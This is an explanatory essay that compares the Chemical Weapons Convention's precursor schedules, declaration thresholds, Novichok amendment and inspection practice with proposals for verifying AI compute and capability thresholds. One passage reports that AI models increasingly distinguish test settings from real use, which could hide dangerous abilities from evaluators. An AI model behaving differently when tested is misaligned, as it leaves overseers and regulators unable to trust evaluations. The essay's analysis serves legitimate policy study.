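# Can AI capability thresholds be verified the way chemical precursors are scheduled?

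## What treaty control of chemicals does, and what AI control would have to copy

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, runs it. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the member states elect an Executive Council of 41, a Director-General manages daily operations, and inspectors oversee the destruction of declared weapons and make routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state may not refuse.

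Many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods, so the inspectors visit commercial chemical plants too. The treaty's three schedules list certain toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them). Sites that handle more than a set yearly amount of a scheduled chemical have to report it, and inspectors can come and check.

Several proposals for international control of AI borrow from this arrangement. Instead of chemicals, they would list the computing used to train a system, dangerous abilities found in tests, or a system's capacity to act without supervision. Whether any of these is similar enough to a chemical depends on the purpose of the chemical lists, which is easy to misunderstand.

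### A ban by purpose

The treaty bans chemicals according to their intended use, not according to whether they appear on its lists. Article II of the OPCW's consolidated text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Purpose-built munitions and equipment also count as chemical weapons. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals by interfering with life processes. This definition covers a very large part of what the chemical industry sells.

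The drafters listed the permitted purposes rather than the forbidden ones: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. A toxic chemical held for any other purpose is a weapon. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, or, more plainly, a "purpose-based ban".

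Chlorine shows why the treaty needed a rule based on purpose. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, but it is also a key ingredient in many commercial products, so no government would agree to ban it. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, people kept asking whether chlorine was really a chemical weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the arms-control blog The Trench, explains that it is one if someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm. The post also notes that the rule covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

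Intentions are hard to inspect, which is why the treaty's words about types and quantities matter. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a few grams of nerve agent but not a warehouse of it, whatever its director intends. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency, and it lets inspectors answer part of the question about motive by checking amounts.

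### Prohibiting is one job and verifying is another

The schedules list chemicals for inspectors to monitor, which is narrower than banning them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the part of the treaty that contains the schedules, states that they identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The treaty's ban is separate from its lists and covers some chemicals that are not on them. Article I forbids members to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, even though the treaty's definition of a riot control agent begins with "any chemical not listed in a Schedule". A plant can also count as a chemical weapons production facility for making an unlisted chemical, if that chemical is usable in weapons and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned.

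*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A ban can exist without any such mechanism, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example. Inspectors could also carefully count something that no rule forbids anyone to have.

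The chemical treaty bans far more than its inspectors routinely check. A state that makes a new nerve agent for use as a weapon breaks the treaty immediately, but routine inspectors may have no particular reason to look for the agent until it appears on a schedule. This gap exists because the checks have to be limited enough for a few inspectors to carry out and for industry to accept.

If governments agreed on a list of things to declare about AI, they would still need to decide what the declarations were meant to protect. In chemistry, states had already agreed to forbid the use of poison as a weapon, and the lists came later as a way of directing attention. An AI treaty could forbid certain uses, certain abilities, or the building of any system above a certain size, and the list would serve a different purpose in each case.

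### What there is to count in AI

The systems at issue are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes. A finished model is essentially a file of these numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers cannot recall model weights after releasing them to the public.

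In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and other material, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They measure a language model's progress at this stage by its pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code during reinforcement learning, and that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Measuring a model before post-training therefore misses some of the skills that might matter for a treaty.

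Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention two figures that often appear in regulatory proposals, 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster running at a peak speed of 10^20 FLOPS would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours. Real clusters run below their peak, so they would take longer.

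The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary from Inside Privacy. A compute threshold is a set number of FLOP that triggers legal or treaty duties.

The other thing a treaty could list is ability itself. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a state must take specified measures. Testers check whether a model has reached it with a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do rather than what it normally does. This is more like an exam than a chemical assay, because the result depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools, extra training and computing that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers gave up too soon. Unlike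 a chemical, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

### The analogy as an argument

Al Ramiah and colleagues call the chemical treaty's focus on precursors "a strong analogy for compute governance". They propose an oversight body modelled on the OPCW, compulsory declarations of data centres, a register of advanced chips and challenge inspections of suspect sites. They prefer compute to capability evaluations as the trigger because compute is quantifiable, regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists, and tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

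The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues differs in one large respect from the chemical treaty it is modeled on. A chemical company that crosses a declaration threshold has done nothing wrong and only has to file a declaration. Under the proposal, crossing the compute threshold is itself forbidden, and the regime is designed to prevent it. That may be the right policy, but it treats compute as both the banned weapon and the scheduled chemical.

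A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather AI chips into declared sites open to monitoring. It cites as a precedent the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared, most of which have since been verifiably destroyed. The precedent shows that governments will disclose sensitive sites, but those facilities were declared so that they could be eliminated, whereas most AI data centres would keep operating. Commercial chemical plants, which keep operating under inspection, seem a closer comparison.

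The basic argument is that scheduling works for chemicals because of six facts about chemicals and states, so it should work for anything else for which those facts hold. Compute, capability and autonomy may each fit some of these facts well and others badly.

Treaty control of chemicals relies partly on *identity*, meaning that an outsider can recognise the item by a test that does not depend on its owner's word. A molecule has the same structure whoever owns it, and OPCW inspectors can take samples and have them analysed. It is less clear what inspectors would sample for AI. They could count the weights in a model file, but could not tell from the file how many operations went into setting them. Autonomy is even harder to identify from a sample, because an AI agent consists of a model plus the software and tools around it, and the same model can act as an agent in one setting and only answer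 questions in another.

*Quantity* requires that some measurable amount tracks potential harm. Ten tonnes of a nerve agent can kill more people than ten grams. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, but the link is loose. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

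Treaty control also requires a declared *purpose* to leave evidence that someone can check. An operator who claims to turn a precursor into pesticide should have pesticide, customers, and accounts in which the amounts add up. An AI developer can declare a purpose just as easily, but a model that writes working software can also help write malware, so the declaration is worth little unless the actual use leaves evidence.

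*Detection* means that others would notice significant undeclared activity in time to act. The definition is limited to significant activity and timely notice because no regime catches everything. The chemical record is mixed. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, part of an arsenal that the Assad government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The bombs had been illegal all along, but they were destroyed only after that government fell.

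The list must also change as fast as substitutes appear (the *revision* condition). The chemical treaty has been slow to do this. The title page of its consolidated text records one round of changes to the schedules, effective in June 2020, 23 years after the treaty came into force. Because AI methods improve quickly, Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed compute threshold to go out of date soon, and they want regulators to have the power to revise it quickly.

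The last condition is *access*, the willingness of states to accept whatever inspection the other conditions demand. The chemical treaty secures this willingness partly with an annex on confidential information and with managed access, rules that let inspectors check compliance while the site protects unrelated secrets. Wasil and colleagues expect that how much openness states tolerate in an AI agreement will depend on how large they think the risk is. It will presumably also depend on what could be stolen, since model weights, unlike a chemical plant, are a file that someone could carry away.

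A regime can survive the partial failure of one of these conditions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the chemical treaty's members have never used its strongest tool, the challenge inspection. Yet inspectors have confirmed the destruction of virtually all the stockpiles that states declared. Sometimes one part of a regime makes up for a weakness in another. Slow revision of the schedules does less damage than it might because the purpose-based ban already forbids new agents as weapons, whether or not they are listed. Scher and Thiergart think that in AI, similarly, physical inspection of data centres could often substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist. Verification would then depend more on access, so this substitution helps only if states let inspectors in.

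## How chemicals are listed and at what quantities they must be declared

The treaty groups chemicals into three schedules according to their usefulness for weapons relative to their other uses. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, the mustard gases, and two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin, all of which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with real civilian uses but modest markets. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now make in bulk. The top bracket on the declaration form for a Schedule 3 chemical is more than 100,000 tonnes a year. In each schedule, part A lists toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors.

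### What puts a chemical on a schedule

Under the guidelines that the OPCW publishes with the schedules, a chemical's listing depends on its history as a weapon, its toxicity, how close it is to the last step of production and the size of its legitimate market.

If states have made or used a chemical as a weapon, that counts towards listing it in Schedule 1 when it has little or no permitted use, and in Schedule 3 when industry makes a lot of it. The guidelines for Schedule 2 do not mention a chemical's history as a weapon. States can also list a chemical in Schedule 1 before anyone has made a weapon from it, if its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent and chemists would expect it to behave in the same way.

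Toxicity matters for all three schedules, but the wording of the criterion weakens from one to the next. A Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, while those of a Schedule 2 chemical "could" and those of a Schedule 3 chemical "might". The guidelines give no lethal dose or other figure, so placing a borderline chemical is a matter of judgement.

The guidelines classify precursors by how much work remains to produce the weapon. Schedule 1 covers chemicals used in the final single step of making a Schedule 1 agent, even when that step happens inside a munition. Schedule 2 covers other chemicals used in the final stage, as well as those that are otherwise important for making the listed agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals needed earlier, to make the Schedule 2 precursors.

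A chemical's schedule often depends on the size of its legitimate market. Phosgene has a worse record as a weapon than many Schedule 1 chemicals, but confining it to a few small laboratories would shut down a good deal of ordinary industry.

States must consider these criteria, but no combination of them automatically puts a chemical on a schedule. Chlorine seems to fit Schedule 3 because it was used as a weapon in war and has a huge commercial market, yet it is on none of the schedules. The purpose-based ban still covers it, so the only effect of leaving it off is that nobody has to declare it as a scheduled chemical.

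### Why some entries name whole families

A list of single molecules would be easy to evade. A chemist could lengthen a carbon chain by one atom and have a compound with a different name and registry number but much the same effect on the human body. The drafters therefore wrote many entries as templates, each with a fixed core and one or more positions that can hold any of a range of carbon groups. Every possible combination counts as listed unless the schedule exempts it by name.

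The first entry in Schedule 1 covers well over a thousand compounds, even without counting those with ring-shaped groups. It allows four small carbon groups in one position and chains of up to about ten carbon atoms in another, and the chains can branch in many ways. The entry names two of these compounds as examples, sarin and soman, and most of the rest have probably never been made.

Templates can also cover chemicals that the drafters did not mean to include. One Schedule 2 entry covers such a broad class of phosphorus compounds that the drafters had to exempt fonofos, an insecticide, by name. Another entry exempts two industrial chemicals in the same way. A broad template needs more of these exemptions when its family contains more useful products. The Schedule 1 families need almost none, because they contain almost nothing that anyone wants to sell.

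An inspector can apply a structural template to a substance that no database contains. When three governments proposed new Schedule 1 families in 2018, they defined each family by its structure alone. The example they gave for each had no number in the Chemical Abstracts Service registry, the standard catalogue of known chemicals.

### The quantities

For most chemicals, the treaty sets two thresholds. A state must report a site to the OPCW if it exceeds the declaration threshold, and the site is open to routine inspection if it also exceeds the larger inspection threshold. The table combines figures from the OPCW's text of the treaty and the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), which tell British companies how to fill in the forms.

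| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (national ceiling: 1 tonne) | Production for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | Every approved facility; laboratories making under 100 g for non-protective purposes are exempt | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk (only BZ, an incapacitating agent) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
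| Schedule 2, part A, all others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis, per plant | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | Production by synthesis, site total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

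Unlike Schedules 2 and 3, Schedule 1 limits how much a country may have. A country may not hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year, and exceeding that limit breaches the treaty. It must produce them in a single small facility with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each. The treaty allows some exceptions, such as one further site that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective work like testing gas masks.

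The last two rows cover chemicals that are on no list. A plant that makes hundreds of tonnes of organic chemicals has reactors, pipework and staff that might also be able to make a scheduled chemical, so under the treaty inspectors there should verify in particular that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. The thresholds are lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many of the classic agents. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. These thresholds are probably the treaty's closest equivalent to a limit on computing power, because they are based on general productive capacity rather than on any particular weapon.

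Measuring against a threshold mostly means adding up masses. In one of the UK government's examples, three plants on a site make 50, 30 and 45 kg of the same Schedule 2 part A chemical. None of them reaches the 100 kg threshold, but the site total is 125 kg, so the company must declare all three. If the plants make 20, 25 and 15 kg, the total is 60 kg and no site declaration is due. A British company below the threshold still has to send its figures to the national authority, which adds them to the country's totals. A mixture with only a trace of a scheduled chemical poses little threat, so in Britain a mixture counts towards the Schedule 3 threshold only if at least 30% of it is the scheduled chemical.

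### One plant over six years

Schedule 2 has the most elaborate timing rules, set out in the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. A site must be declared if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, or if its operator expects to pass it in the next one. The same window applies to inspection, but with the higher threshold.

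Suppose a plant consumes 0.8 tonnes of a Schedule 2 part B precursor in 2027, 6 tonnes in 2028 and 12 tonnes in 2029, and then stops using it. The thresholds are 1 tonne for declaration and 10 tonnes for inspection.

The plans for 2028 trigger a site declaration, but consumption in 2027 does not because it is below both figures. States must declare expected activity at least 60 days before the year begins, so the deadline here is 2 November 2027. If the company already expects to use 6 tonnes, its government must declare the site by then, while the plant is still consuming less than a tonne a year. If the company decides on the expansion later, the government must declare it at least five days before the additional activity starts.

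During 2028 the site must be declared but is too small for routine inspection. Its government reports the 6 tonnes within 90 days of the end of the year, by 31 March 2029. By then the site is already open to inspectors, because in autumn 2028 the company forecast 12 tonnes for 2029, and a forecast above 10 tonnes is enough. Inspectors could arrive before the plant has used more than 10 tonnes in 2029, or any at all.

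The treaty calls for a first inspection within one year of the first declaration. That deadline works for a plant that starts out above 10 tonnes, but it is hard to apply to this one, which was first declared a year before it was large enough to inspect.

The plant uses none of the precursor after 2029, but the 12 tonnes still count through 2032 because the look-back is three years. The site therefore remains declarable and open to routine inspection until 1 January 2033, or longer if the company plans to start again. For a Schedule 3 chemical the look-back is only one year, so a plant that stopped production at the end of 2029 would no longer be declarable by the start of 2031.

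The long look-back period makes it hard for a plant to avoid routine inspection by alternating busy years with idle ones, but a plant can still avoid it by staying just under the threshold. A site that consumed 9.9 tonnes every year would use 99 tonnes in a decade without becoming liable to routine inspection. Its government would still have to declare it every year, and another state could request a challenge inspection. The drafters accepted this gap to spare small users from routine inspection.

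### How states amend the schedules

An ordinary amendment to the treaty needs a special conference at which no member votes against it, followed by ratification. Changes to the schedules can be made faster. After a member submits a proposal, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. All members then have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of its approval. In the one case so far, the Council's 90 days ran from the day of submission, so an uncontested change should take about a year. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all the members.

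That one case concerned the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018, attackers used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers, but Russia denies any part in the attack. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any of the schedules.

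Within weeks, diplomats were discussing adding it. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that Guatemala raised the idea on 4 April and that Russia itself suggested two weeks later that the Director-General draft a change. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes that the states calling for the change did not fully understand that only a formal proposal from a member could start the process. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

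The Council recommended the joint proposal on time, on 14 January 2019, 90 days after its submission, but one member objected within the time allowed, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Kelle identifies the objector as Russia. Russia also had its own five-part proposal. Some parts overlapped with the joint proposal, while another covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched in the Cold War. The Council rejected Russia's proposal, largely because the OPCW's staff judged that one part did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia submitted a modified version without that part in September. The members' conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

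The new entries came into force on 7 June 2020, the date given in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). That was 27 months after the attack and 600 days after the joint proposal, which was itself filed about seven months after the attack. Without the objection, the proposal would have become final in about April 2019 and taken effect that October, so the dispute delayed the listing by roughly eight months.

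Counting from the attack makes the system look faster than it was, though. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but chose not to raise them in the treaty negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to advertise a new class of nerve agent to other states. A former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, later published what he said were the structures. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but, Kelle writes, had no information that could confirm any of it. Any public list has this problem, because adding a weapon to it means telling the world that the weapon works.

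The six months' notice before a change takes effect gives laboratories time to prepare their declarations, but it also gives others time to remove what they would have had to declare. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a state did not have to declare a Novichok facility if it had dismantled it before the entries came into force. Russia had announced in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, that it would demolish its old chemical weapons research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated.

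The wording of the new entries mattered as much as their timing. Two are broad templates that cover large families of Novichoks. A third lists only one further Novichok, because that was all Russia had proposed. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this single-molecule entry left a "dangerous" loophole for close relatives of the listed compound, and recommended listing its whole family. Kelle reports that after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned that August, OPCW analysis found a nerve agent that was on no schedule and combined structural features of several of the chemicals added in June. According to *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the agent apparently belonged to the branch of the Novichok group that the new entries had mostly missed.

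So the amended list was out of date within about two months, and a wider template would probably have closed the gap. The poisoning was illegal whether or not the chemical was listed, but listing has practical effects. The OPCW has added data on some of the newly listed chemicals to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples. The Australia Group, 42 countries that coordinate export controls on such materials, responded to Salisbury by adding Novichok precursors to its list.

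### Drug precursors and their substitutes

Substitution is a constant problem for the United Nations system for controlling drug precursors, while the chemical weapons schedules have had one embarrassing public case. The 1988 Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances has two tables of chemicals that traffickers use to make illegal drugs, and its members, 191 states and the European Union, monitor trade in them. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body of 13 experts, oversees the system. Exporting governments notify importing governments of shipments in advance through the INCB's online platform, which handled nearly 28,000 notifications in 2024.

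When a table entry makes one precursor hard to buy, traffickers can switch to a closely related chemical that is still legal to ship, as long as they can turn it into the drug. The INCB calls some of these substitutes "designer precursors", chemicals with no known legitimate use. Manufacturers make them because they are not on the list, so customs officers have no instruction to stop them. The buyer then converts them into the controlled chemical or something equivalent.

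A chart in the INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) shows that governments have added 12 precursors of ecstasy, amphetamines and fentanyl to the tables as individual substances since 2014. The INCB classes half of them as designer precursors. Each addition followed seizures, a proposal and a vote, and suppliers could see from the new entry which molecule to stop selling.

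Regulators have responded by acting before new substitutes reach the market. Governments recently listed 16 designer precursors together, drawn from two groups of closely related chemicals. Some were presumably included because chemists could predict that they would be the next substitutes. In resolution 65/3, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs encouraged governments to control groups of related chemicals, as well as individual substances, in their national laws. The INCB welcomed this in its report for 2022 as a way to disrupt the series of substitutes that tends to follow each international listing.

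The INCB also keeps a surveillance list of chemicals outside international control, with extended definitions that cover common derivatives and other substances that a chemist could convert into a listed precursor. The list comes with recommended steps for governments and companies but creates no new treaty duty. Since 2022 governments have been able to send each other voluntary notices about shipments of unlisted chemicals. In 2024 these covered more than 700 shipments, compared with 28,000 under the compulsory system, but governments can extend the voluntary scheme to a new chemical without waiting for a vote. Article 13 of the convention, which does not depend on the tables, asks members to prevent trade in any materials and equipment for illegal drug production.

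Group listing met little resistance in this case because the 16 substances had no legitimate buyers to object. The same was true of Schedule 1 of the weapons treaty. When a chemical family includes ordinary commercial goods, listing the whole family requires exemptions, draws objections from industry and slows the vote, so a supplier of substitutes would do best to look in those families. The two systems also face different opponents. Drug traffickers are numerous and lose money every week that a precursor is unavailable, while the states and assassins who might want an unlisted nerve agent are few. This difference may explain why the chemical weapons schedules went 23 years without a change while the drug tables have needed one every year or two.

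### Why chemicals suit a list

A molecule has a fixed structure, so a government can define a chemical it forbids or counts in a line of text that laboratories in any country will read the same way. It can also define a group of chemicals by a structural template, because a chemist can determine whether a previously unknown compound fits it.

A chemical also has a mass, so quantities can be added and compared. A company can total the output of three plants, a ministry can total the figures from its companies, and an importer's figure should match the exporter's. The rules about mixtures and neighbouring plants are fiddly, but two honest accountants applying them would reach the same number.

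The danger of a given mass of a chemical also stays much the same. Ten tonnes of a precursor will make about as much nerve agent in 2029 as it would have in 1993, when states signed the treaty. The thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 in the UK government's 2025 guidance match those in the original treaty, and no large increase in the amount of poison chemists can make from a kilogram has forced states to lower them. New agents do appear, and the Novichok case shows how slowly states add them to the schedules, but old entries rarely become useless.

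That last advantage may be weakening. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), by its scientific advisers' working group on artificial intelligence, notes that software for planning chemical syntheses could identify routes that bypass the traditional precursors. The advisers mainly had in mind the OPCW using such software to see which chemicals to watch next. They also judged that making and handling toxic chemicals still takes considerable human expertise, which limits the immediate risk. If the software does make substitutes easy to find, the weapons schedules will start to have the same problem as the drug tables, and amending them takes a year even when everyone agrees.

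## How chemical inspectors check declarations, and what they have missed

A company fills in a declaration form, and its government forwards it to The Hague. The OPCW checks declarations through routine inspections, which imply no accusation and which the state has no right to refuse. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, describes one of these visits from the first telephone call to the signed report. The treaty sets most of the procedure, so visits in other countries should be much the same.

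### From the first call to the signed report

The OPCW chooses which sites to inspect using software that weighs how risky a plant appears from its declared data and when it was last inspected. In Britain, inspectors visit Schedule 1 facilities every two or three years on average, and Schedule 2 sites every three or four. The guide gives no estimate for other sites because too many factors affect how often they are inspected.

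| Type of site | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Past records that inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team lands | No limit | Three years |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before it reaches the site | 96 hours | Three years |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 24 hours | One year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 24 hours | One year |

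The team usually has two to four members. British officials meet them at the airport, check their passports and sealed equipment bags, and stay with them throughout the visit. At the plant, the company gives an opening briefing of up to three hours on what it makes, where and in what amounts. The inspectors need this briefing because they arrive knowing little about the plant, and declarations do not describe its manufacturing processes.

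Inspectors' instructions generally require them to confirm that the declared data are right, that nobody on the site is making or keeping undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that scheduled chemicals are not going to a prohibited use. At plants that make only unlisted chemicals, the main aim is to check for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

The inspectors then walk round the site and ask to see production units, control rooms, warehouses and waste treatment, as well as disused plants, the first-aid room and the fire station. The guide's checklist for companies includes gas detectors, fume cupboard filters and the medicines that first-aiders keep. These details presumably matter because nerve agent would endanger the people making it. A plant with antidotes and heavy air filtration that its declared products do not require would have to explain them, even if its accounts were in order.

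In the last stage, inspectors check the paperwork. At sites with scheduled chemicals, they work out a mass balance, accounting for everything that came in, went out or stayed. Suppose a plant began the year with 3 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor, bought 42 tonnes and ended with 5. It must account for 40 tonnes. If batch records show that it consumed 37, invoices show that it sold 1 and waste records cover 1.5, then half a tonne is unaccounted for.

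If 500 kg of a weapons precursor is missing from 40 tonnes, the gap is a little over 1%, and faulty gauges or residue in pipes could explain it. The normal margin of error covers more material at a bigger plant, so inspectors who check the totals catch large diversions much more reliably than small ones. Even so, the check makes a diversion laborious to hide, because the company has to falsify its purchase, production, sales and waste records so that they still agree, and its suppliers and customers hold copies of some of them.

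At plants making unlisted chemicals there is no mass balance, and inspectors only check the total that the plant produced in the previous year.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team drafts its preliminary findings, which the company and the government can correct before everyone signs. A final report usually follows in about two weeks. Small errors, such as an outdated company name, are common, and the company fixes them in its next declaration. A badly wrong quantity or an undeclared plant counts as an "issue requiring further attention", and the state has to correct and resubmit the declaration. The most serious entry is an "uncertainty", which inspectors record when missing documents make a mass balance impossible or when they could not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production. A site that keeps poor records or restricts access too much therefore cannot get a clean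 report just because inspectors found nothing wrong. According to the UK government, uncertainties are very rare and suggest to every other member that the state is not complying.

### Samples and laboratories

Chemical analysis depends much less on the honesty of the people being inspected than records and tours do. Inspectors use it only occasionally in industry, mostly at Schedule 2 sites, and usually add two inspectors to the team when they do. Plant staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch.

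The usual instrument separates a sample into its components, then breaks the molecules of each into charged fragments and records how many fragments there are of each weight. This pattern is called a mass spectrum. The OPCW keeps a database of reference spectra for scheduled chemicals and related compounds, including the substances they decay into. If the spectrum of a component from a pipe in the plant matches the reference for sarin, and the component took as long as sarin does to pass through the instrument, then the pipe held sarin.

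Anyone with the same type of instrument and the same reference can repeat the comparison. When samples leave the site, the treaty requires at least two OPCW-designated laboratories to analyse them. Designated laboratories are in several countries and keep their status by passing regular tests in which they identify chemicals hidden in trial samples. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample and run its own analysis. A government that distrusts the plant, the inspectors or one of the laboratories therefore still has evidence it can check. All of this depends on chemicals having the property called identity in the first section.

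A laboratory can only report what is in a sample. Inspectors need seals and a record of everyone who handled the sample to show where it came from, and other evidence to show who was responsible. The OPCW used this method in Ukraine in 2024. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2025), two designated laboratories independently assessed samples from the front line before the OPCW reported further use of riot control agents. The analysis could identify the agent but not who had fired it.

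Finding nothing proves less than finding something, because a clean sample from one reactor is little evidence of what is in the reactor next door. At industrial plants, inspectors analyse samples on site or at a nearby facility if they can. Otherwise they may send them to designated laboratories, but only if the government agrees.

### Letting inspectors in without giving secrets away

Chemical companies worry that inspectors will learn their recipes, and managed access is meant to prevent that. A company can clear unrelated papers from an office, cover equipment, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet out of many to see. The company cannot prepare a harmless one in advance because it does not know which one they will pick.

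A company that uses these measures must still show that it complies. The UK government warns firms to use them sparingly, because routine covering-up makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. As a similar safeguard, inspectors analysing samples on site can run the software in a "blinded" mode that reports only matches with scheduled chemicals.

Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, inspectors may ask only for the information they need for their task, and OPCW staff see sensitive material only if their work requires it. The company agrees the report's secrecy grading. Before the team leaves Britain, officials check that it has erased its computer drives and is taking no documents without permission. With narrow exceptions, it is a crime to leak information obtained under the British law that implements the treaty.

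The annex probably doesn't make violations much harder to detect, because inspectors only need to answer narrow questions. They can establish that a reactor holds no nerve agent without learning which catalyst makes the company's paint dry faster.

### What a clean report is worth

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections, and roughly 5,000 sites were liable to them. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years. They visit Schedule 2 sites far more often, while many plants making unlisted chemicals wait much longer. Britain receives about ten inspections a year. The OPCW's annual budget of €83 million pays for inspections as well as laboratories, investigations and the work in Syria.

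A clean report on a Schedule 2 site is good evidence that the declared quantities are about right, because two to four specialists have had up to four days to check three years of records and have walked through the plant. It is also fairly good evidence that nobody was making Schedule 1 chemicals there during the visit.

The evidence is thinner for a plant making unlisted chemicals. Its operator gets five days' notice, and the inspectors have only one day and seldom take samples. An operator could stop a small illicit batch and clean up during the notice period, though residues would be harder to remove and staff could still remember the batch. The deterrent is the fairly low chance of a visit that year, multiplied by the chance that the operator makes a mistake.

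Routine inspections cannot rule out undeclared sites, however many come back clean, because the software that selects sites draws only from the declared list. A factory that its government left off the list would never be selected, even with more inspectors or better instruments. Inspectors can look elsewhere only if one treaty member accuses another.

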